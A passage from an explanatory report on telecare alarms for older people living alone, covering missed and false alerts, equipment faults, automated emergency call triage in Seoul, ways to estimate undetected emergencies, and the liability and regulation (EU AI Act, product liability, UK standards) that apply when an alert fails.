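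On 20 March 2024, his carers could not contact him in the morning or evening. That evening someone found him dead from a brain bleed caused by an injury. Lee gives no time of death and does not mention a pendant call that day, so it is unclear whether a key safe would have saved him, but it would have let the carers see him in the morning instead of leaving without knowing his condition.

The case also shows that a service can't always rely on relatives. Tully's relatives were very supportive, but they were also caring for their terminally ill mother. A family in that position may agree to be first on the contact list and still be unable to leave the house when the call comes.

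Telecare providers often make holding a key a condition of service, and Wilcox recommended that they do the same for linked fire detection. Whoever installs the equipment should test the key and record the code where the operator can pass it to any responder. If there is no key, then when the first responder sets out, the operator should also call someone who can force the door, without waiting for a report from the doorstep. A failed visit by a carer should also count as an alert, with its own escalation time.

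### False alarms and the emergency services

If a service sends a crew to every alert, its false alarms take up crews who also have to respond to everyone else. Alarm receiving centres accounted for 39,719 false fire alarms in the year to March 2025, about 109 a day. According to NFCC, these made up 35% of the false alarms that equipment caused in dwellings. The number had risen 45% in five years and 85% in ten.

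NFCC attributes part of the growth in false alarms to telecare. But the 39,719 include false alarms from outside eldercare, because alarm receiving centres also monitor fire alarms in other people's homes. These alarms all came through a centre that should have filtered them, so they do not directly measure what happens when devices call a fire service themselves. The figure also excludes real fires reported by the same centres, so it cannot show what share of their calls was false.

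Over the last decade, fires in England killed an average of 102 people a year who were over 65 and lived alone. If linked detectors prevented one in ten of these deaths and caused as many false alarms as all the centres do now, there would be roughly 3,900 false alarms for each life saved. A service willing to make 10,000 needless trips to avoid missing one fire would consider this worthwhile. The comparison leaves out the harm to people whose emergencies have to wait for a crew, which depends on how busy the local fire service is.

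Comparable figures for ambulances are harder to find. Taking Care reports that about 5% of its more than 1.1 million calls in 2023 needed help or action. If every call had sent out an ambulance, ambulances would have made over a million needless journeys that year for one company's customers. That total includes any test calls, which a service could easily exclude, but it is still a strong reason to check pendant calls first and keep immediate dispatch for signals such as smoke, where a few minutes matter more.

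Published counts of emergency calls from watches and phones rarely separate automatic calls from manual ones, or older people from other callers. In Gwangju, a city in south-western Korea, 77,868 of the 289,597 calls to 119 in 2024 were silent or misdialled, about 27%. Asia Business Daily's *Significant Decrease in Unanswered and Misconnected 119 Emergency Calls in Gwangju* (2025) reports that such calls fell 11% from the year before, and attributes the drop to follow-up texts and other measures. A text can quickly identify a phone that dialled from a pocket, but an older person lying out of reach of the phone cannot answer it, so a service should not treat an unanswered text as a false alarm.

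The police have the same problem. 이데일리's *나도 모르게 눌린 'SOS'...스마트폰 오조작에 몸살 앓는 치안* (2026) describes a 33-year-old who left a show to find six or seven missed calls from the police. A phone button pressed accidentally in a pocket had triggered a call for help. The police were calling back to rule out an emergency, but they could not tell from the unanswered calls whether the person had collapsed.

김 (2026), in *119 비긴급 상습신고 관리 강화…반복 땐 '자동음성' 대응*, reports that Korea's 119 emergency service will be able to answer habitual non-emergency callers with an automated voice, after guidance and warnings. Crews will still go if staff judge that there is an emergency. Applying a rule like this to telecare devices would be dangerous, because a home with a faulty detector could look like a habitual caller. The telecare service should repair or replace such a detector before the emergency service starts to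 doubt calls from that home.

### When software takes the emergency call

Seoul's 119 emergency centre has 720 lines, and callers can end up on hold during heavy rain or a large disaster. In March 2025, the city began a trial of an automated call-taker that can handle up to 240 waiting calls at once. According to the Seoul Metropolitan Government, callers tell the system what has happened and where, and it rates the urgency of each call and passes urgent callers to staff first. It also checks for several similar reports from one area, which may point to a larger fire or a collapse.

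Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* reports that the software took 11,434 calls in four months and classed 2,250 of them, about a fifth, as urgent. There is no count of urgent calls among the other 9,184. If 1% of those were urgent, about 92 emergencies would have waited behind less serious calls. But the software should be compared with what callers had before, and a person on hold gets no assessment. The city planned to extend the software to some calls in normal times, with a pilot in the second half of 2026, and to have staff monitor its answers in real time at first.

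This means one machine could report an older person's emergency to another. The city's announcement doesn't mention calls from telecare devices, but the trial software runs when lines are overloaded, and such calls may be more common then. For example, a storm that cuts power or internet connections could set off home alarms just as it fills the emergency lines.

Call-takers who ask questions rely on answers that the caller may be unable to give. Apple's watch plays a recorded message with coordinates, and its wearer may be unconscious. Software that judges urgency from the caller's replies might rank a repeated recording below a frightened person describing a flooded road. It would need a separate rule for calls from devices, so that unexplained silence raises their priority.

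Korea's home gateways offer a better starting point, because the national system also sends information about each emergency to 119 electronically. With a data link, a device could report which sensor raised the alert and when, whether anyone has spoken to the person since, and where to find the key. The call-taking software would not have to infer any of this from a recording. A dispatcher should still review these reports, since the device and the software could otherwise both accept a false alarm, or both dismiss a real one, without anybody having tried to reach the person.

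## Finding the emergencies that raised no alert

A service may have no record of a fall that raised no alert, whereas a false alarm leaves a record such as a logged alert, a phone call or a wasted visit. The service can therefore calculate the positive predictive value from its log but not the sensitivity, and a fault can look like an improvement. Suppose that, in the illustrative service of 1,000 wearers, 100 wearers' devices stop working for a year. False alarms drop from 18,250 to 16,425, and the positive predictive value stays at about 4%. Real alerts drop from 800 to 720, which looks like 80 fewer falls.

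An emergency can fail to raise an alert for five main reasons, listed here in the order in which they arise. (An alert that an operator wrongly closes is also a missed emergency, but it at least leaves a call record.)

| Reason | Where a service can find evidence of it |
| --- | --- |
| The person had no device | Hospital discharges, waiting lists, cancelled contracts |
| The person was not wearing the device | Carers' observations, movement readings from the device |
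| The device was broken | Fault reports, test presses |
| The signal did not get through | Missing test signals, notices from phone companies |
| The software did not recognise the event | Care and ambulance records, interviews |

### No device, or one left off

John Franklin lived alone in a warden-controlled flat. After breaking his hip in March 2024, he spent about 11 weeks in a series of hospitals. *John Franklin*, a coroner's report (Murphy, 2025), criticises his discharge on 19 May because he was at high risk of falling and went home without a pendant. His care notes record that an alarm was installed on 22 May. If he had fallen between carers' visits in those first three days, nothing would have raised an alert.

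His long lie came after that gap. On the evening of 27 May, a carer recorded putting the pendant around his neck. At 9:13 the next morning, a visiting worker found him on the floor without it, and he said he had been there since dark. He developed pressure wounds, and the long lie probably caused one of them. He died in October of complications from his recent falls, and frailty contributed to his death.

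Supplying the pendant earlier would not have helped on a night when he wasn't wearing it. It is also unclear who knew he had one. The manager of the team arranging his care told the inquest that she did not know whether an alarm was in place when he fell. She said he agreed on 24 May to have one ordered, but the care notes record its installation two days earlier. To avoid this confusion, a service could count a person as protected only once a test call from their home has succeeded.

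Carers can also help to measure how often people wear their alarms, but they should record whether the person is already wearing the alarm when the carer arrives. A note that a carer put the pendant on at 20:48 is weak evidence that the person wore it for the rest of the night. The device's accelerometer may provide better evidence, because its reading stays almost constant when the device is left on a bedside table.

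Some people have no device because of a service's own rules. Under the *2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내*, the guidelines for South Korea's national service, a local centre with 1,000 sets of equipment can keep about 200 people on its waiting list. The centre must turn down applicants whose tampering would stop the equipment from working, and it can end the service for someone who refuses three equipment checks. These rules free equipment for others and raise the share of devices that work. But they could also exclude someone like the 84-year-old with dementia who kept unplugging the sensors, and the service's figures would then leave out that person's emergencies.

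### A fault that somebody had reported

Anoush Summers was 77, frail and living alone in Hackney, east London, with carers visiting twice a day. On 6 January 2024, somebody reported that her wrist alarm was broken. She fell sometime after 4:45 p.m. on 11 January. A carer found her at 9 the next morning, still wearing the alarm, and she died of hypothermia two days later. The coroner's report, *Anoush Summers* (Buckett, 2024), concludes that the lack of a working alarm delayed her discovery and probably contributed to her death.

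Somebody had noticed the fault, so this was not strictly a silent failure. But the company that provided the alarm service did not repair or replace the alarm, and carers made about ten visits between the report and the fall without getting it fixed. None of them had training in testing wrist alarms. The last carer to see her before the fall had not read the care notes and did not know the alarm was broken. Hackney Council said nobody had reported the fault to it, according to the BBC's *Council warned over broken alarm after woman dies*, although the council's standard agreement requires care providers to test equipment and report faults.

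The last carer would have learned from a test press that Summers could not call for help. But this was already known from the earlier report, so testing alone would not have protected her. Each fault report also needs a repair deadline and some temporary protection, such as a spare alarm or extra check-in calls. If she had already fallen by 9 p.m., an unanswered check-in call then could have brought help about 12 hours earlier.

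The 2022 equipment specification in the *2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내* gives the supplier five days to collect a faulty device and install a replacement if necessary. That is as long as the gap between the fault report and Summers's fall. For billing, the specification also treats a repair period of up to ten days as normal operation. A commissioner should therefore ask whether a supplier's uptime figure counts homes waiting for a repair as working.

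The Korean guidelines are clearer than the Hackney arrangements about daily checks. Care workers who already visit a user's home check that the equipment is working and plugged in. Residents are advised that the gateway uses about 500 won of electricity a month, well under a dollar, and that it stops working if unplugged.

### Alarms that lost their phone line

The UK is replacing its analogue phone network with digital lines, which carry calls over the internet. An analogue line draws power from the telephone exchange, but a digital line needs a router that runs on the home's electricity. Some older alarms also cannot send their tones reliably over a digital line. Ordinary calls may still work, so the resident may not discover the problem until they press the alarm button in an emergency.

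A phone company can also disconnect an alarm deliberately. In late 2023, Virgin Media told Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, about serious incidents involving telecare customers it was moving to digital lines. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023), a case page since updated with the decision, describes two breaches between August 2022 and December 2023:

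- Virgin Media did not properly identify and record which customers had telecare, so some did not get the support they needed during the move.
- It disconnected customers whom it knew to have telecare, and their devices could not reach a monitoring centre until it restored the line.

In the second breach, Virgin Media disconnected customers who had not engaged with the move. According to Ofcom (2025), this put thousands of people at direct risk of harm. But someone who does not answer letters about a phone line may have dementia or be in hospital.

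Ofcom fined the company £23.8 million, reduced by 30% from £34 million because the company admitted liability and settled. The decision concerns the treatment of vulnerable customers, and Ofcom made no finding on a separate rule that requires uninterrupted access to emergency services. Ofcom's summary does not give the number of people who had an emergency while their alarm was cut off.

NFCC reports at least two deaths linked to personal alarms that failed after digital upgrades, but does not name the phone companies involved. The true number could be higher, because a death is counted only if someone connects it to the alarm.

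Virgin Media now keeps contacting customers who do not respond, instead of disconnecting them, and has contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them move. Other companies may also have trouble identifying telecare customers. Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT* reports that Ofcom found a risk of staff errors when BT checked whether customers had telecare.

About a million UK phone lines had yet to switch from analogue in early November 2026, according to Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line* (2026). The analogue network closes in January 2027 (Moore, 2026, in *Openreach*). A telecare service knows which homes have its alarms, so it can ask every client for their switching date and arrange a test call for that day. Councils that need to replace equipment can consult the Department of Health and Social Care's *Digital telecare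 commissioning guidelines* (2026).

### Test signals and backup power

A device can report that it is working by sending an automatic test signal at regular intervals. If a signal does not arrive, the monitoring centre should treat the silence as an alert and contact the home. The longest time that a fault can go unnoticed is then

interval between signals × number of missing signals needed to raise an alert + time until somebody sees that alert

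Korean gateways send their status every four hours by default. If a centre waits for two missing signals, to avoid following up every brief loss of connection, a fault can last up to eight hours before it raises an alert. If staff check these alerts only at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., the fault can go unnoticed for another 15 hours.

The next table shows how the interval affects a service with 1,000 homes, 500 device faults a year and one emergency per person per year. It assumes that staff respond as soon as one signal is missing, so a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average.

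| Interval between tests | Longest unnoticed fault | Emergencies a year during unnoticed faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | Six months | 125 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 21 |
| One week | One week | 5 |
| One day | 24 hours | 0.7 |
| Four hours | Four hours | 0.1 |

Once tests are daily, faster repairs prevent more missed emergencies than more frequent tests do. If each repair takes five days, about seven emergencies a year will happen while people wait for repairs. Cutting repair time to one day would prevent between five and six missed emergencies a year, while testing every four hours would prevent fewer than one.

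A test signal checks only the equipment that sends it. A gateway can report normally while the button on a wrist alarm is broken. Korean workers test the equipment when they visit, but most users are due a visit only every six months, and a video call can replace one visit a year. A wearable alarm should therefore send its own signals, and somebody should press its button regularly.

The *2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내* also requires battery-powered devices to report their condition through the gateway, and to do so immediately if the voltage falls below 90% of its rated level. The gateway must have a backup battery that lets it call for help for at least two days without mains power. Such a battery might have helped the man in Cambridge whose pendant failed after a power cut. Most of these gateways use the mobile network, so they do not depend on a home router.

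If the connection fails, the gateway stores its readings for up to 15 days and sends them when the connection returns. They arrive too late to bring help, but a service can search them for emergencies that happened during the outage.

Since 2026, Korea's local centres have also had to send the local authority a monthly list of people with five or more days of no detected activity, lost power or missing data, with the reason for each case. Workers should already be monitoring the equipment continuously, so the list mainly shows the authority which problems they have left unresolved. It is too slow to be the main safeguard, because a gateway that fails just after one report may not appear until the next. The list also leaves out devices under repair, so an alarm like Summers's, reported broken but not yet fixed, might appear only in the separate repair figures.

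NFCC wants alarm receiving centres in the UK to have robust fault monitoring during the digital switchover. Commissioners can test this by unplugging a few devices without warning and timing how long the centre takes to call.

### Looking for missed emergencies

To find emergencies that raised no alert, a service has to compare its alerts with other records, because test signals cannot reveal a pendant in a drawer or a fall that the software did not recognise. It can start with every ambulance call-out, hospital admission and care note that suggests an emergency, and look for an alert between when someone last saw the person well and when someone found them. The comparison should include everyone the service is responsible for, even if their device was broken or had not arrived.

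Each of these records is incomplete. Ambulance records leave out people who got up with a neighbour's help, and hospital records leave out most people without injuries. Care staff may not hear about a fall, as the Tokyo video study showed.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, especially if the service chooses people at random. Suppose it phones 100 of its 1,000 clients each month, and in one month four describe an emergency that raised no alert. The best estimate for all clients that month is 40, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 11 to 99. If clients keep reporting four a month for a year, the estimate for the year is 480, with a range of roughly 350 to 630. Interviewers should also ask whether the person was wearing the alarm and, if not, why.

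A worker can test the equipment directly by pressing pendants in bathrooms, bedrooms and gardens at different times of day. If 300 presses all reach the centre, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. This applies only to the kinds of home and equipment in the test, and it does not show whether clients would be wearing their pendants or able to press them.

Interviews cannot include people who have died, so the service also needs to review deaths. For each one, it should check when the last test signal arrived, whether the person was wearing the alarm and whether any fault report was outstanding. Franklin died about 20 weeks after his long lie, so a review limited to deaths within 30 days of a fall would have missed his case. The service should also review long lies, without waiting to see whether the person survives.

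Coroners' reports help identify causes, but they cannot show how common each one is. NFCC thinks telecare failures are probably more widespread than the few cases that reach an inquest would suggest.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete records

A care service can use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many emergencies appear in neither of two records. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second.

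Suppose the alert log for one year contains 120 confirmed emergencies. Interviewers who have not seen the log find 80, of which 48 are also in the log. The estimated total is

emergencies in the first record × emergencies in the second ÷ emergencies in both

= 120 × 80 ÷ 48 = 200

The log contains 48 of the 80 emergencies that the interviewers found, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all emergencies, its 120 entries imply a total of 200. The log and the interviews together cover 152 different emergencies, so about 48 are in neither. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 170 to 225.

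The calculation assumes that appearing in one record doesn't change an emergency's chance of appearing in the other. Ambulance records often violate this assumption, because an alert can be the reason an ambulance comes. Suppose there are 200 emergencies, and 120 raise an alert. Ambulances attend 90 of those 120 but only 20 of the 80 that raised no alert. The formula gives 120 × 110 ÷ 90, or about 147 emergencies. The service would conclude that its sensitivity was 82%, when it was really 60%.

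The estimated total will instead be too high if mobile responders deal with most alerts and nobody calls an ambulance, because few emergencies will then be in both records.

The method can also fail when both records tend to miss the same people. In the next example, people with regular carers are more likely both to wear their alarms and to have their falls recorded by someone else.

| Group | True emergencies | In the alert log | In care or hospital records | In both | Estimated total |
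| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular carers | 150 | 120 | 90 | 72 | 150 |
| No regular carers | 150 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 150 |
| Everyone combined | 300 | 150 | 105 | 75 | 210 |

The combined calculation undercounts emergencies by 90 and puts sensitivity at 71% instead of 50%. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for the second group depends on only three matches. With one match it would be 450 emergencies, and with six it would be 75.

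Mistakes in matching the records can also distort the estimate. In the first example, if misspelled names or wrong dates hid eight of the 48 matches, the estimate would rise from 200 to 240.

Random interviews usually make a better second record than ambulance call-outs, because the method works if either record is equally likely to include every kind of emergency. But the method cannot count emergencies that had no chance of entering either record. If someone without an alarm falls, gets up after two hours and never tells anyone, the estimate will not include that long lie.

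## Settling who is responsible when an alert fails

When a service discovers that someone lay on the floor without help, it needs to find out who could have prevented it. At least seven parties control part of the alert and response process, and many failures occur where one party's work meets another's.

| Party | What it controls | Example of a failure between parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Sensors, software, default threshold, updates | An update changes how the software detects falls, and nobody tells the care home |
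| Installer | Position of the equipment, first test call | The speaker unit is too far from the room where the person usually sits |
| Phone or internet company | The connection | It moves a home to a digital line without knowing that an alarm depends on it |
| Alarm receiving centre | Questions, closing of alerts, choice of responder | It passes a case to a service that declines it |
| Care provider | Checks during visits, response by its staff | Carers notice a fault and assume that somebody else has reported it |
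| Commissioning authority | Choice of equipment, terms of the contracts | No contract covers the days between a fault report and a repair |
| The person and their family | Wearing and charging the device, keys, contacts | The first relative on the list cannot leave home |

Under Hackney Council's standard agreement, Anoush Summers's carers were supposed to test her wrist alarm and report faults. But according to Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council warned about elderly woman’s death*, the care company, Supreme Care Services, said that the alarm supplier, Livity Life, was responsible for testing, maintenance and repair, and that no contract required Supreme Care Services to "supply, maintain, repair or replace" the alarm.

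The council and the company contradict each other about testing. They may not contradict each other about reporting, because a company can have a duty to report a fault without having a duty to repair it. In their statements, neither gives anyone the job of protecting Summers until the repair. A commissioner can look for such gaps before signing a contract, while they are still easy to close. The commissioner can list likely failures, ask each party separately who must notice each one, who must fix it and by when, and then check whether the answers conflict.

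### Does the EU's AI Act cover alerts to care staff?

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex covers AI intended to classify emergency calls, to dispatch or prioritize emergency first response services, or to triage emergency patients.

A system that alerts only care staff probably falls outside point 5(d). Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that warns of a situation requiring emergency services, without anyone having made an emergency call, is covered only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to dispatch those services. Emergency services here are those that each member state recognises, such as police, firefighters and ambulance crews. A night carer, a daughter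 or a telecare company's own responder would not normally count.

The draft has no example from telecare, so the classifications below are inferences from its general rules and its other examples.

| System | Within point 5(d)? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling lamp that alerts care-home staff | Probably not | It does not dispatch an emergency service |
| Software that ranks alerts for a telecare company's own responders | Probably not | The responders are not a recognised emergency service |
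| Software that recommends which alerts need an ambulance | Probably | It helps decide when and where to dispatch one |
| AI detector that reports falls directly to the ambulance service | Probably, if the report triggers dispatch | No one else decides whether to send help |
| Watch that phones the emergency number after a fall | Unclear | The watch decides to call, but a dispatcher decides whether to send anyone |
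| Software that rates the urgency of calls to 112, the EU emergency number | Yes | The draft lists this use as high-risk |

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so adding a person who approves each decision would not take a system off the list. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that only flags life-threatening calls in a queue and leaves the decision to a call-taker. An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks might cover software that gives a crew the facts about a home without judging how urgent the case is.

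The Act applies only to AI, and rules written entirely by people generally do not count as AI. A fixed rule that sends an alert when no door has opened for 48 hours is therefore probably outside the Act, whoever receives the alert.

A system bought to alert care staff can become high-risk if someone gives it a second use. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential services, and the European Commission lists software that allocates limited home-care hours as an example. It would probably also cover a council's use of activity sensors to recommend whose care visits to cut. Another entry covers AI for evaluating workers. Timing responses to find weak points in a service may be acceptable, but software intended to rate individual carers by their response times could be high-risk.

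This reading could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. A supplier that relies on the draft should keep a written explanation of its classification and review it when the final version appears.

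### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need independent safety assessment under other EU laws.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For example, a private telecare company and a council might both start using the same ambulance-dispatch software in November 2027, each in a version made for that kind of customer. The council would have to comply by August 2030, but the company might never have to if the design stayed the same. Makers often update AI software, so how many systems stay exempt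 will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, and build in event logs and human oversight. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system
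- monitor how it works and manage the data that go into it
- keep its logs for at least six months
- report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities
- tell workers about a system used in their workplace, and tell people when AI assists decisions about them

Public authorities must also register their use. Compliance is currently harder to demonstrate because technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared. It covers quality management, so it cannot be used to determine how many falls a detector may miss.

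Connecting a product to a new service can shift these duties to a different company. If a telecare company adapts a detector designed to alert care staff so that it can send ambulances, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, the original maker must give the telecare company technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. But the maker has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A telecare company should look for that wording before it builds a dispatch service on another company's detector.

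Some duties already apply to systems that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers must take steps to help their staff understand the AI they use, though the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A company whose software makes check-in calls must also make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

### When an alert system is a medical device

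An alert system that notifies only a nurse may still be high-risk if its software is a medical device. In the EU, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software sold to predict or diagnose urinary infections has a medical purpose. A fall detector sold only to summon help is a borderline case, because summoning help is not in itself diagnosis or treatment.

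EU law generally requires independent assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. If that software uses AI, it will usually be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028, even if a nurse reviews every alert. The amended Act does not class a product as high-risk if it needs independent assessment only because of radio interference or similar risks, so a wireless pendant is not high-risk merely because it contains a radio.

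The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also rely on the maker's intended purpose. US law defines a device by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or another condition. However, the Food and Drug Administration has said in guidance on software that it does not intend to enforce its device rules for apps that let a patient or carer send an emergency notification to first responders. That wording fits an app with a help button better than software that detects falls automatically.

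A buyer should compare the intended purpose a supplier has registered for a product with what the supplier advertises. If the supplier registers the product as a general alarm but advertises that it detects infections, the buyer may be paying for a function that nobody has assessed.

### Korea's AI law and insurance for workers

South Korea's framework law on AI took effect in January 2026. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI in listed fields that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The list includes health care, medical devices and government decisions about who qualifies for public services, but it does not name emergency dispatch. An ordinary fall alarm therefore does not seem to be high-impact, though it could be if it is a digital medical device or part of a health service. Under the law, companies are expected to check this in advance, and they can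 ask the science ministry to confirm the answer.

*2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내*, the official guidelines for the national telecare service, makes the supplier responsible for installing and repairing equipment, local centres for monitoring users, and municipalities for supervising those centres. When there is an accident or somebody dies alone, the municipality must quickly find out what happened and report to the province and the health ministry.

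Municipalities must also guide local centres to insure their emergency workers against injury and claims of professional negligence. If a worker forgets to follow up an inactivity alert and the client's family sues, liability insurance makes the family more likely to be paid and protects the worker, whose basic pay is about 2.16 million won (roughly $1,500) a month.

Insurance that covers workers' mistakes may not help when the detector never raised an alert. A commissioner needs to check that the supplier has separate cover for defective products and software, and that neither policy excludes a failure to summon help. Otherwise the family may have to wait while the two insurers argue over whether the device or the worker failed.

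Residents can be liable too. Under the guidelines, a user or guardian who deliberately loses or damages the equipment may have to pay for it. Services should apply this rule carefully to people with dementia.

### British standards are mostly voluntary

The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) describes the UK telecare sector as highly fragmented and partly unregulated. British Standards exist for most stages of the work. BS 8684 covers assessing a person's needs and designing, installing and maintaining the system. BS 9518 covers how alarm receiving centres process alerts. Others cover fire detection in homes and alarms in sheltered housing. These standards bind a company only if a law or contract requires it to follow them.

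The main certification scheme is the Quality Standards Framework, run by the independent body TEC Quality. Joining is voluntary and costs money. Fewer than two thirds of the 155 alarm receiving centres are certified, so at least 52 are not. The share of people whose alarms go to uncertified centres could be much higher or lower than a third, because centres vary greatly in size.

In August 2026 NFCC called on the UK and devolved governments to review regulation of the sector. It wants an outside body to accredit all providers, operators to have accredited training, and councils to buy only from certified suppliers. It cites eight coroners' reports from 2017 to 2025, including those on the Clealls, Mr YZ and Summers, and argues that the same problems have recurred for 20 years with little concrete action.

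These problems keep recurring, which is a good reason to make some requirements compulsory, since a company with poor practices can currently stay outside the scheme. But compulsory certification would help only if the standards were good enough, and Mr YZ's operator had followed the industry's guidelines. NFCC also does not compare missed emergencies at certified and uncertified centres, and it wants the government to fund independent research on patient safety.

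So far, the sector has preferred to improve its own rules. In its reply to the coroner in Mr YZ's case, TSA promised to review its standards rather than call for legislation. A voluntary scheme can change faster than a law, but nothing obliges it to. Another objection to regulation is its cost. Centres are already merging, and expensive requirements could speed this up. NFCC itself regards the mergers as a risk because more calls then depend on fewer centres.

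A council can act without waiting for either side by requiring BS 8684 and BS 9518 in its contracts, which would give it a legal remedy if a supplier ignored them.

### A coroner's warning does not decide liability

The coroners' reports that NFCC cites are warnings, not judgments against the companies they name. *Prevention of future deaths reports in inquests* (2026), by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains the procedure. A coroner who finds a continuing risk of deaths and believes action is needed must report the risk to anyone who may have the power to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it will do or explain why it will do nothing. Every six months, the Chief Coroner publishes a list of recipients that missed the deadline.

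Coroners identify concerns but do not prescribe solutions, and under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 their conclusions must not appear to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. Buckett's finding about Summers's broken alarm therefore did not make the alarm supplier, the care company or the council liable for her death. Her family would have had to prove a claim in a civil court.

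A coroner's report can still affect a later case. Coroners publish their reports online and send those about health and care to the care regulator. If an alarm company keeps using a script like the one in Mr YZ's case and another person dies, it will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### What a family would have to prove

Most claims about a mishandled alert depend on negligence. A family has to show that the company owed the person a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused harm by doing so. Causation is often the hardest part to prove because the alarm company did not cause the fall, so the family must show what difference earlier help would have made.

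Suppose an operator wrongly closed an alert from someone with a brain bleed who would have had a 40% chance of surviving with prompt help. An English court would generally reject a claim for the death, because the person would probably have died anyway. A claim for pressure sores after 14 hours on the floor would be easier, since help in the first hour would probably have prevented them. Either claim needs evidence of when the person fell and when help could have arrived.

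The EU's revised product liability rules help people whose device or software failed. They apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so alarms already in people's homes generally stay under the old rules. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Four changes are especially relevant to alert systems:

- Software counts as a product, whether it is inside a device or supplied separately.
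- A digital service can count as part of a product if the product needs it to work and the maker controls it. An online service that analyses a pendant's readings could qualify.
- When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider its failure to prevent damage if that is its purpose.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply.

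Under the third change, not every missed fall is a defect, because the legal test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no detector catches every fall. A maker that advertises detection of "100% of falls" raises that expectation, while one that publishes an 80% sensitivity from a field test can better defend an individual miss. The last change gives makers a strong reason to keep their logs.

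A purely human mistake, such as an operator closing a call too early, falls outside these rules and is still subject to national negligence law.

### Whether contracts can limit liability

Alarm contracts often cap the company's liability, sometimes at a small sum, or exclude it altogether. In the UK, a company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The EU's product liability rules also prevent manufacturers from using a contract to avoid their liability to an injured person.

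The law varies by state in the United States, where companies have had more success. Three decisions by New York's highest court show the limits, although all three concerned business premises.

In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a monitoring company received fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper and did not pass them to the fire department. The court held that the contract protected the company against claims for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence, which means something close to reckless indifference. It let the gross negligence claims go to trial. In *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993), burglars had entered a gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had not wired. The court considered this ordinary negligence at most, so the contract protected the company.

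In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), a bank alleged that its alarm companies had known for weeks that the equipment was malfunctioning but had not investigated or told anyone. The court held that this could amount to gross negligence, although a separate insurance clause still barred part of the claim.

If courts applied the same reasoning to eldercare, a company that chose a poor sensor might still be protected by its contract, while one that ignored a known fault for weeks might not. A court might also be less willing to enforce a liability clause against an injured older person than against a bank. Families in the US should therefore read the clause before buying, and a public commissioner should refuse a cap so low that the supplier loses little when its alarms fail.

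### Records that make a failure traceable

Whichever law applies, the parties need to be able to reconstruct what happened. They can do most of this from five kinds of record: the signal, the software version and threshold, who saw the alert, what they decided and why, and when help arrived. The following example of a fall at night is invented.

| Time | Record | Kept by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:10:00 | Fall score of 0.62, threshold of 0.50, software version 4.2 | Maker |
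| 02:10:20 | Alert reaches the alarm receiving centre | Centre |
| 02:12:00 | A named operator opens the alert and calls the person | Centre |
| 02:15:00 | Operator sends a mobile responder because nobody answered | Centre |
| 03:05:00 | Responder reports being with the person | Responder |

The person waited 55 minutes: 20 seconds for the connection, one minute and 40 seconds in the queue, three minutes for the check and 50 minutes for the journey. The service should therefore look first at its responders. With only the first and last entries, the maker, the centre and the responder could each have blamed another for the delay.

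The clocks must show the same time, because if the responder's phone is four minutes slow, the journey in this example will appear to have taken 46 minutes. Each party should set its clock automatically from a common source, and nobody should be able to change an entry without the change being recorded.

The record should give the reason for a decision as well as its time. Coroners raised concerns about record-keeping in 23 of the 142 reports to acute hospitals that DAC Beachcroft studied from 2025, and failure to record the reasons for decisions was a recurring example. An entry such as "closed, accidental" doesn't show whether the operator heard a clear explanation or a mumbled "OK". The centre should keep the recording of the call and note what the person said, what the operator knew about their condition and which rule allowed the operator to close the alert.

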